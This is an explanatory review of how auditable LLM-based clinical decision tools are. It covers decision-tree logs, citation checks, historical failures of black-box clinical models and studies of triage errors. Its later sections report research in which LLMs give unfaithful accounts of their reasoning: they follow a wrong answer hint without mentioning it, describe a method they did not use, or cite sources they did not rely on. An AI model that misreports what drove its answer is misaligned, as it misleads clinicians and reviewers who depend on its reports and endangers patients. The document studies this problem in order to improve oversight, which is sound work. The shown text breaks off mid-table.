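# Interpretability and auditability of LLM-based medical decision systems

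## What auditable means for a clinical AI tool

Clinical decision support is software that helps a clinician decide on diagnosis, treatment or referral. Developers now build much of it around large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to read and produce language. From a patient's own words or a doctor's notes, an LLM can suggest a diagnosis or estimate how soon the patient needs care. An LLM is also a black-box model, which means that nobody can tell from the numbers inside it why it gave a particular answer, although its makers can inspect all of those numbers and see its inputs and outputs.

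*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how clinicians at morbidity and mortality conferences go back over a missed diagnosis and ask what they knew at each step and why they did or did not order a test. A clinical AI tool is auditable if its decisions can be examined in the same way, so that a reviewer can reconstruct a past decision, find the step at fault and test a correction. This depends a great deal on what the tool records.

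### One message, four records

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old man writes to his clinic's triage tool, which sorts patients by urgency: "I get a tightness in my chest on the stairs. It started this morning. It goes off when I sit down." The tool recommends a routine appointment. Chest tightness that began a few hours ago calls for urgent assessment even if rest relieves it, so this is under-triage, which means sending a patient to less urgent care than he needs. Two days later he has a heart attack, and someone at the clinic has to work out what happened.

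If the clinic kept only the message and the answer, a reviewer could tell that the disposition, the level of care the tool sent the patient to, was wrong, but little else. The LLM may have missed "this morning", or it may have detected the phrase and given it no weight.

Cited sources give the reviewer a little more information. The answer links to a guideline passage on stable angina, which recommends outpatient assessment for chest pain that comes with exertion and settles with rest. The passage exists and the tool quotes it correctly, but it doesn't apply to this man, and the reviewer still can't tell why the tool applied it to him.

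Written reasoning, the step-by-step text an LLM produces before or with its answer, comes closer to making the tool auditable. If the text reads "exertional, relieved by rest, consistent with stable angina, non-urgent", the reviewer can see that the time of onset is missing and suspect that the model ignored it. But the reviewer can't confirm this from the text, because written reasoning can omit what drove the answer.

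The last record comes from a tool built on a decision tree, a fixed sequence of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. Each question is a node. The log of the man's case looks like this:

| Node | LLM's answer | Words it relied on | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Any chest pain or tightness? | Yes | "tightness in my chest" | Node 2 |
| 2. Present now, at rest? | No | "goes off when I sit down" | Node 3 |
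| 3. Any episode in the last 12 hours? | No | none found | Routine appointment |

These rows are the decision path: the questions, answers and rules that led from one patient's data to the output. The mistake is at node 3. The reviewer changes that answer to "yes", runs the tree again and gets "emergency assessment". She now knows which reading failed and can try a different wording of the question, though she still doesn't know, and may never learn, why the LLM failed to connect "this morning" with the last 12 hours.

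### Terms that people run together

A model's interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how it turns inputs into outputs. It is high for a decision tree with three nodes and very low for an LLM. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision that a separate method produces afterward, for instance by highlighting the words it rates as important. An explanation's faithfulness is the extent to which it identifies what actually drove the output.

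*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the way the system works, from its plausibility, or how convincing it looks to a person. In the paper's example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the answers with highlighted words more and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. So neither a clinician's approval of an explanation nor better performance with it is evidence that the explanation is faithful.

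They also warn that any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be verified, and this applies to the chest-pain tree. An LLM might first form an overall impression, such as stable angina, and then fill in whichever node answers lead to it. The log would look just as orderly, but it would be unfaithful to how the LLM reached its conclusion.

Auditability is a property of the whole system and its records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors, defines it for AI agents as the requirement that their decisions and actions "must remain reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties". Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, also tie auditability to examining records after the event, and distinguish it from explainability, which concerns how or why an output came about. A tool can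 have one without the other. A one-line rule is perfectly interpretable, but nobody can audit its past decisions if the clinic has overwritten the data it ran on. The chest-pain tool, by contrast, has a black box at every node, but a reviewer could still find the fault.

### How far a citation gets a reviewer

Many proposals for trustworthy clinical AI rely on citing sources. Alu and Oluwadare (2026) present the one most explicit about auditing in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, but they have not built or tested it. The software would translate the clinician's words into standard medical terms, search a curated library of guidelines and studies, and have an LLM write an answer that links each claim to a retrieved source. A second model would check that the cited text supports the answer. The library would also log its updates, so that an auditor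 could see which version of a guideline was current when the answer was written.

In their worked example, a clinician asks about fluids for a patient with suspected sepsis and a mean arterial pressure of 60 mmHg. The software maps "low blood pressure" to the code for hypotension, retrieves the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline and recommends 30 mL/kg of intravenous crystalloid. It also shows that the guideline makes this a strong recommendation based on low-quality evidence. It then writes a tamper-evident log entry with the time, user, session, query, a cryptographic fingerprint of the patient data, the identifiers of the retrieved documents, the "inference chain" and the output.

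If this patient also had severe heart failure, a large volume of fluid could do harm. An auditor could use the log to confirm that the guideline exists and says what the tool claimed, and might also confirm that the software opened the part of the record that mentions the heart failure. To see whether the heart failure affected the recommendation, the auditor would have to look at the inference chain, and when an LLM does the reasoning, that field contains whatever intermediate steps the LLM wrote. Bao and colleagues, discussing a different system that links its diagnostic reasoning to medical sources, make the general point that attribution alone does not establish how individual patient findings affect a decision.

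Citations also vary in quality as evidence for claims. Peng and Feng would ask whether each cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for this user and this decision. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026) found that 7% of 2,736 references on orthopaedic questions were fabricated. Support for claims has improved a good deal. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that between 50% and 90% of responses from seven older models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) counted the clinical claims that a model backs with a word-for-word quotation, and seven of nine models reached 94% or more on the strictest count.

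A citation can pass both checks and still mislead about where the answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement and faithful if the model relied on the document. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested faithfulness in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They had a model answer a question from five passages, copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. The citation moved to the altered passage for about 14% of the statements on two Wikipedia-based question sets and 9% on a third, though the passage that supported the statement was still there. On a set drawn from the wider web, it moved for only 3%. The model was small and the questions were not medical, so the rates may not carry over to a clinical product, but the same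 problem could still happen in one.

### A five-part test

The chest-pain case suggests what to ask of any tool that its makers call auditable:

1. Is the record complete?
2. Did the recorded steps produce the decision?
3. Can a reviewer place an error at one step?
4. Can the reviewer run the case again with one thing changed?
5. Can someone correct the fault without disturbing the rest?

Published definitions of "auditable" agree most on completeness. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that ties technical decisions to the people who own and approve them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists what an agent's log should hold, including inputs, calls to other software with their parameters, outputs, and plans the agent rejected. *AI Agent Observability in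 Finance* (2026) adds the model version and configuration, since vendors update hosted models without notice. Alu and Oluwadare's sample log entry has no field for the model version or configuration.

An auditable tool also needs its files organized so that people can find what they need. In *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), a study of agents that develop financial strategies, an LLM acting as auditor searched the records of 44 runs. It found all the requested evidence and could replay all 44 decisions when the files were arranged by stage and linked, but it found 43% of the requested evidence and could replay none of the decisions when the same files were in no order.

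The second condition is that the log is faithful. The usual check is an ablation test, which removes one piece of the input or system and reruns the system to see whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the version for explanations, in which researchers erase the words that an explanation ranks highest and expect a different answer. They are wary of the test's assumption that each part of the input contributes independently, which can fail in medicine. If a blood test and a scan both point to pancreatitis, removing either one may not change the output, even though the tool used both.

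The main medical source on locating errors is *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022). It adapts a procedure from *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji and colleagues, 2020), which was designed for companies auditing their own AI development. The stages are scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. *The medical algorithmic audit* calls for separate records for each component of a system. It also counts a correct output as an error if the process behind it was clearly flawed, because this signals a high risk of future errors. A distinct, recurring pattern of errors is called a failure mode. For example, one hip-fracture detector erred on 2.5% of cases overall but on 50% of those with abnormal bones or joints.

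That audit finds the kind of patient on whom a system fails, but not necessarily the step where it goes wrong. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) reviews each decision in turn, which is closer to how the hospital conference works. An LLM judge scores each decision for potential harm based on the evidence available at the time, and clinicians score a sample to calibrate the judge. The scorers know the patient's final diagnosis but don't see later evidence or the name of the system.

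An auditor can test a model by changing an input, rerunning the case, and checking whether the output changes. Liu and colleagues compare this kind of adversarial testing to counterfactual reasoning, and point out that an outside auditor can do most of it through a web portal, without seeing inside the model. But an LLM may give different outputs on identical runs, and if it does, a new answer after one finding is removed proves little. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* proposes that auditors sample past decisions, replay them unchanged, and report how often the replays match the originals and why any diverge.

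The fifth condition is stricter than these frameworks. According to Liu and colleagues, developers can repair a fault by retraining the model, moving its threshold or changing the workflow, while a hospital can add human checks, restrict the tool's use or withdraw it. Retraining can alter answers for patients the fault didn't affect, and a threshold set to give fewer false alarms misses more true cases. A tree allows a smaller repair because rewording node 3, for example, doesn't change the disposition of patients whose path never reached it, provided that the LLM answers each node separately.

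### Rules, and what they cost

Rule engines are an old kind of software that does well on all five conditions. They apply written rules and always give the same output for the same input, so replay is trivial and the logged steps are the ones that produced the answer. The quality of the answer is a separate matter, and studies of it often use three measures.

Imagine 1,000 messages, 50 of them from people who need emergency care. A tool flags 60 messages as emergencies, and 40 of those are real. Recall, the share of true cases caught, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are true, is 40 out of 60, or 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

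F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

The ten missed patients are cases of under-triage, and the 20 false alarms are cases of over-triage, in which patients are sent to more urgent care than they need. Accuracy is 97%, but a tool that flagged nobody would score 95%. None of these figures identifies what to repair. But suppose the logs show that seven of the ten missed patients got a wrong answer at node 3. If rewording node 3 fixes those seven and causes no new false alarms, recall rises to 94% and F1 to 0.80.

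The best-known early system of this kind is MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to advise on antibiotics for serious infections. It used several hundred if-then rules, and a doctor could ask why a piece of information was needed and see the relevant rule. In a blinded evaluation in 1979, outside specialists rated its choices at least as highly as those of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty. It never entered routine use. Specialists and programmers had to write every rule by hand, and doctors had to type answers to a long series of questions for each patient.

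Later projects tried to spread the work across hospitals. A clinical guideline is a published set of recommendations for managing a condition. From the late 1980s, researchers devised formal languages for writing guidelines as rules that computers could interpret and hospitals could share. One of these languages, Arden Syntax, still left each hospital the tedious work of filling in the references to patient data, because every hospital stored its data differently.

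Alu and Oluwadare call the early rule-based systems "intrinsically auditable", and the present-day obstacles they describe seem much like the old ones. Somebody has to keep the knowledge base current and settle conflicts between guidelines. Much of the important information about a patient is in free-text notes, where "MS" may mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis. A rule engine can't use "It started this morning" until a person or program converts it to a "yes" at node 3 of a decision tree. In MYCIN's day, a doctor did that at a keyboard. An LLM can now do it in seconds, and some developers also use LLMs to draft the trees from the guidelines.

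## How hidden failures in black-box clinical models have been found

Long before LLMs existed, hospitals used statistical models to decide who needed a bed or extra care. Some had serious faults, a few of which went unnoticed for years. Researchers found these faults in different ways, and a readable decision path would have helped much more in some cases than in others.

### Asthma as a protective factor

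In the mid-1990s, a project at several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted patient characteristics. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, so chance gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

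*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the project's systems, which learned if-then rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept them alive. Testing the system on more records from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed the problem, because those records contained the same pattern.

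The researchers inferred that the neural network must have learned the asthma rule too, since it was trained on the same patients, but nobody saw the rule inside it. They could have fixed that fault, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they had no good way to tell what else the network had learned. So they chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see and change that weight.

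They were right to worry. About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate kind of readable model on 9,847 of the pneumonia patients and tested it on another 4,352. It adds up a separate curve for each characteristic, plus a few terms for pairs of characteristics:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts it to a scale on which the contributions add up. Each fⱼ is a curve a doctor can look at, such as risk by age, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair such as age and cancer. Anyone who distrusts a term can delete or redraw it without retraining the model. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly above logistic regression's 0.843.

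The asthma pattern reappeared, and the model also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, perhaps because those patients get care sooner. In a talk titled *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said that the 1990s network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had known because the rule-learning system happened to produce no rules about them.

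A decision path for a single asthmatic patient would have shown asthma lowering the risk score, and most doctors would have objected at once.

### A sepsis score that outsiders couldn't read

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first version was a form of logistic regression, so in principle it was as easy to interpret as the pneumonia model that replaced the neural network. But it was proprietary, and hospitals often install such tools without first testing them on their own patients.

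In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan compared Epic's scores with what had happened to patients there. They found an AUC of 0.63, well below the company's own figures. MedCity News (2021) described this as classifying 63% of patients correctly, which isn't what AUC means. It also reported that the model raised alerts on nearly a fifth of all hospitalized patients and seldom caught a case that clinicians had missed.

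Part of the disagreement with Epic was about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Another likely cause, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics usually already suspect an infection, so some of the alerts would have repeated what they had just concluded.

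A published list of weights, or a decision path for one alert, would have shown the antibiotic term but not how well the model worked at a particular hospital, which varied widely. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), external tests of the first version gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that the new version uses a clinical definition of sepsis and trains on each hospital's own patients. It combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret than the regression it replaced, but it performs better. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for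 the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Results like this add to the debate over whether black boxes are acceptable in medicine. The new version still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set for a recall of 60%, its precision was 13% to 26%. More than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

Large US health systems have used commercial risk scores to choose patients for programs that offer extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used scores and traced its racial bias to its target, the quantity it was built to predict.

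The model was trained to predict each patient's health care costs. Black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally sick White patients, and the model gave them lower scores. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a program that provided extra help. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

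The developers had chosen to make the score predict costs, so this was known without opening the black box. By some measures of accuracy, cost looked like a good proxy for health. A decision path would have listed a patient's insurance claims from the previous year and the cost they predicted, and every step could have been correct. Seeing how the score worked was not enough to protect these patients, because nobody had checked whether people with the same score were equally sick.

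Obermeyer and colleagues made that check by linking the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients to their diagnoses and laboratory results. The data covered 2013 to 2015, so the bias had affected patients for years before the paper came out. They point out that outsiders can often document a disparity but seldom explain it, because companies keep their algorithms private. They had the model's inputs, objective and scores, so they could trace this disparity to its cause. They later worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which sharply reduced the disparity in tests.

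*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses this case and the Epic model to argue that health systems often don't settle who is responsible for monitoring and correcting clinical AI.

### Chest X-rays and the marks on them

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups built models that seemed to detect the disease from chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) showed that such models relied partly on features unrelated to the disease. Developers had often taken images of infected patients from one collection and images of everyone else from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the diagnosis.

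DeGrave and colleagues used post-hoc explanations, including maps of the pixels that most affected the output. Besides the lungs, these maps highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. Accuracy also dropped on X-rays from other hospitals. Testing at another hospital doesn't always reveal a shortcut, though, because the same shortcut may work there too. The researchers therefore called for explanations of this kind before any such model is used clinically.

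An image model has no decision path to read. If it had one, any radiologist would have seen that a step that depended on a letter in the corner of the film was absurd.

### LLMs and clinical guidelines

Researchers can also check whether LLMs request the right information. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested three models based on Llama 2 on the cases of 2,400 real patients, each with one of four abdominal conditions such as appendicitis. The models received each patient's history and had to request examinations, laboratory tests and scans before giving a diagnosis.

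The models did not follow clinical guidelines. Every guideline called for a physical examination, but one model requested it in only 64% of cases. None consistently ordered all the necessary laboratory tests, and their treatment advice was inadequate most often for the sickest patients. The models diagnosed 46% to 55% of patients correctly when they had to request information, compared with 59% to 68% when they received all of it at the start. Small changes in wording also affected their diagnoses. Asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" lowered one model's accuracy on inflammation of the gallbladder by 10.6 percentage points.

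Newer models do well on triage, a related task, but the recent tests don't repeat Hager's check against guidelines. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), ChatGPT-5.5 chose an acceptable level of care in 89% of 150 responses to respiratory cases and under-triaged 5%. Grok 4.1, the weakest of the three models, under-triaged 13% of responses overall and 22% in high-risk cases.

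### When the answer format changes the result

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026, under-triaged 52% of emergencies. They wrote 60 short cases and presented each in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's race and sex. The model had to answer with one letter, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

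In borderline cases, a remark that friends or family had played down the symptoms raised the share of recommendations that shifted from 3% to 13%. The headline figure, 33 errors in 64 responses, comes from only four cases: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without measurements such as blood results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary set of textbook emergencies such as stroke, the model under-triaged none of 128 responses.

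The model's explanations seemed to account for the asthma errors. They described raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, then played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues believe this is how the failure happened, which assumes that the explanations are faithful.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same 60 cases on six other models. They rewrote each case in a patient's words without changing the facts, and asked for either a free-text answer or a single letter. The table gives the number of responses, out of 12, that recommended the emergency department. Two LLM judges scored the free-text answers and sometimes disagreed.

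| Emergency case | Original prompt, letter | Patient's words, free text | Patient's words, letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Under-triage rate | 17% | 50% | 21% |

Every free-text answer counted as under-triage was only one level less urgent than the benchmark's answer. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones, get seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. The judges had to score this as "within 24–48 hours". The physician who audited the scoring also did not agree that the asthma case required the emergency department, as the benchmark specified.

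The format can also have the opposite effect. On a separate asthma case, drafted by LLMs under a physician's direction, three models recommended emergency care in at most 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter, and in every run when they answered freely. An earlier version of the paper concluded that natural conversation corrects triage failures, but the authors have since withdrawn that as a general claim. The new results also don't rule out triage failures in ChatGPT Health, which the experiment didn't test. Because the models generated a new answer for each format, the experiment can't fully separate a change in their advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

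A log containing only the letter is a poor record for an auditor. It should also include the full answer, if there was one, and the exact instructions on how to answer.

### Looking inside the model

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise*, tried to find where inside a model the format has its effect. They used three small models with public weights, which let them read the internal activity. Each model received the same case text, either alone or followed by an instruction to choose a letter.

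One of their tools was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. The medical features they had identified were active while the model processed the case but inactive when it chose an answer letter. They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the model's internal activity whether emergency care was an acceptable answer. Probes on the case text had AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00 in both formats. At the point of answering, the AUC fell to between 0.80 and 0.88 in two of the models and to about chance in the third.

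These models read from left to right, so an instruction at the end can't change their activity on the words before it, and some of the similarity between formats was guaranteed. The drop in similarity at the point of answering is more informative. It fits the theory that the problem arises when the model turns its reading of the case into an answer. But when the researchers altered features linked to the format in the smallest model, at most two of 60 answers changed, so those features correlate with the problem but may not cause it.

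The effect also depended on the model. Free text raised accuracy by 17 percentage points in the smallest model and lowered it by 10 in a larger one from the same family. Reshuffling which letter stood for which level of care alone raised the smallest model's accuracy when answering by letter from 55% to 70%, almost as high as with free text.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, went further and tried to correct errors by changing the model's internal activity. Their main model, a small version of Qwen, caught only 65 of 144 hazardous cases, but a probe on its internal activity separated hazardous cases from benign ones with an AUC of 0.98. The gap between the model's performance and the probe's may be smaller than it looks, because a physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real patient messages. A probe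 that could only tell physician-written cases from real messages would have an AUC of about 0.83.

They then tried four ways of changing the model's internal activity to make it catch more hazards. The best one corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but lost 4 of 65 correct detections. Another, tested on a different model, corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but lost 25 of 47 correct detections, which was no better than random changes. So a reviewer who could see the warning signal inside the model would still have had no reliable way to fix the fault by changing its internal activity.

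### Anchoring on the chief complaint

A triage nurse starts by asking what brought the patient in, and the answer is called the chief complaint. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested whether LLMs use the information that comes after it. They showed six models 425 simulated conversations between nurses and patients, one stage at a time, and asked at each stage for an urgency level from 1 to 5. They measured agreement with the correct levels on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and large errors count more than small ones.

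With a complete patient record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. With the conversations, they scored lower at every stage, and giving them more of the conversation didn't reliably raise their scores. The pattern was similar in 50 conversations written by clinicians, and turning on the models' built-in reasoning didn't remove it.

To test which turns mattered, the researchers deleted or moved parts of each conversation. Deleting the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint, changed the scores at every stage, while deleting later turns made almost no difference. When the researchers moved the first four turns to the end, the scores returned to normal as soon as those turns appeared. This suggests that the models depend more on the complaint's content than on its coming first, although shuffling the whole conversation also changed the scores.

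The later turns did contain useful information. Three clinicians read 50 of the simulated conversations and could choose when to decide. They waited longer than the models and all scored at least 0.887, while the best model scored 0.295. When asked, two of the models could also pick out warning signs from the later turns. Yet in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could read, the probability of the correct level typically fell two- to sixfold over the conversation.

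### What probing can establish about one patient

Most of these findings are averages. If deleting later turns leaves average agreement unchanged across 425 conversations, agreement may still have risen in some and fallen in others. A reviewer who wants to know what happened to one patient has to test that patient's case.

An auditor could run an ablation test on the message from the man who wrote to his clinic about tightness in his chest, deleting "It started this morning" and running both versions many times. If the tool recommends a routine appointment about equally often with and without the phrase, the phrase made little or no difference to his triage. This is direct evidence about his case, and the auditor needs only the original setup and the ability to rerun it. The test doesn't show whether the LLM missed the phrase or discounted it.

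A probe trained on many other messages to detect recent onset might help with that question. A positive reading on his message would suggest that the information was available inside the model, though a probe can be wrong about any one message. The clinic would need access to the model's internal activity, which vendors of hosted models don't usually provide. The reading also wouldn't show that the model had used the information. Testing that would require changing the signal to see whether the recommendation changed, and so far such interventions have seldom had the intended effect.

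## Whether a model's written reasoning can serve as the record

Any clinic can cheaply store the reasoning a model writes, while few can inspect the model's internal activity. The text also resembles the notes doctors write to justify a decision, with the findings first, then the likely diagnosis, then the plan. Many researchers already treat it as an explanation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, had an LLM classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used written reasoning. About 22% relied on the reasoning as an account of how the model worked, in arguments that would fail if the account were wrong. Among the medical papers, which the researchers also checked by hand, 14 of 35 did so.

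### What the text would have to do

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for written reasoning to count as a faithful explanation. They are easiest to see in the chest-pain case, where the written reasoning was "exertional, relieved by rest, consistent with stable angina, non-urgent".

The first is causal relevance, which means that changing a step should change the conclusion. If someone replaces "relieved by rest" with "not relieved by rest" and the model still recommends a routine appointment, that step had no effect on the recommendation. The second is causal dependence, which means that the conclusion has to come from the written steps. Suppose the clinic's software had also given the model an old note describing the man as an anxious, frequent caller. If the model recommended a routine appointment because of the note and used the angina reasoning only to justify it, the text would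 fail this condition, however sensible it looked.

The third condition, completeness, requires the text to include every factor critical to the decision. The angina reasoning omits the time of onset, but it is incomplete only if the model took the onset into account and another factor outweighed it. In that case, the reviewer will look for the fault in the wrong place.

The last condition, soundness, requires the reasoning to follow accepted standards such as logic. It is poorly suited to an audit, because a faithful record of a bad decision has to show bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues themselves say that faithfulness doesn't strictly require soundness.

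Models can fail the completeness condition on very simple tasks. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined a calculation with remembered patterns for adding numbers of roughly that size. When asked how it had reached the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

### Removing the findings a model cites

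*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to answer in up to five reasoning steps and, for each step, quote the words in the question that it relied on. The researchers then blanked out the quoted words, one quotation at a time, and asked the question again.

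Removing the text that a step quoted from the question changed the answer for only about 10% of steps, and the figure was similar for all three models. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the reasoning often didn't drive the answers. But the model reasons afresh after the text is removed, so the test measures whether the answer depends on the finding that a step cites, not whether it depends on the step itself.

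Sometimes the evidence also remains elsewhere in the text after a phrase is removed. In the paper's example, a six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair, and white blood cells with large vacuoles containing microbes. These point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder of the immune system. The researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentioned several hospital stays "due to his bacterial infections". The edit removed almost no information, so an unchanged answer couldn't show that the model had ignored the infections.

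Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, which they take as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. This pattern holds only for the rates of correction and harm. Removals corrected an average of 31% of ChatGPT's wrong answers and spoiled 5% of its right ones. But ChatGPT started with 92 right answers and eight wrong ones, so the removals spoiled more answers than they corrected, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 90%. The model was also often unsure about the questions it got wrong, and almost any change to such a question might tip it toward another option.

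### Wrong hints

In another experiment, which is harder to explain away, the researchers added a line to each question stating that a particular option was correct. When the hint was correct, the models got 99% or 100% of the questions right. The table shows the results when the hint was wrong.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Mentioned using the hint |
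|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0 of 100 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51 of 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0 of 100 |

A reviewer who had only ChatGPT's or Gemini's explanations could not have told where the wrong answers came from. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint more often, but still omitted it in 39 of the 80 cases where Claude chose the hinted option. Claude followed the hint about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned it. The researchers counted mentions with a program that searched for phrases such as "based on the hint", so the true number of mentions may be somewhat higher.

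Developers train these models to follow instructions, so it isn't surprising that they relied on a line stating the correct answer. The closest clinical equivalent would be a referral letter that names a likely diagnosis. A doctor might reasonably give the letter some weight, but a colleague reviewing the case would expect the notes to mention it.

A subtler influence had almost no effect. The researchers gave the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always B, then a question with a different correct answer. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. Barez and colleagues cite an older experiment in which a similar trick lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%, so findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

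### A score for the reasons a model cites

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, turned the removal test into a number, the causal faithfulness score. They ran six models on 150 MedQA questions. One was GPT-4o-mini, and the others were models with public weights, including two specialized in medicine. Each model answered and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again:

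CFS(q, m) = |{c ∈ C : A(q \ c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

C is the set of concepts that model m cited for question q, A(q) is its original answer, and A(q \ c) is its answer after concept c is removed from the question. The score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer.

Their worked example concerns a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother took lithium early in the pregnancy and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The question is what further tests would probably show. GPT-4o-mini chose option A, low parathyroid hormone, on the grounds that the baby had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition that affects the heart, face and parathyroid glands.

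| Concept the model cited | Answer after removal | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features (jaw and palate) | Unchanged | Unused |
| Cardiac anomalies | Changed to B | Causal |
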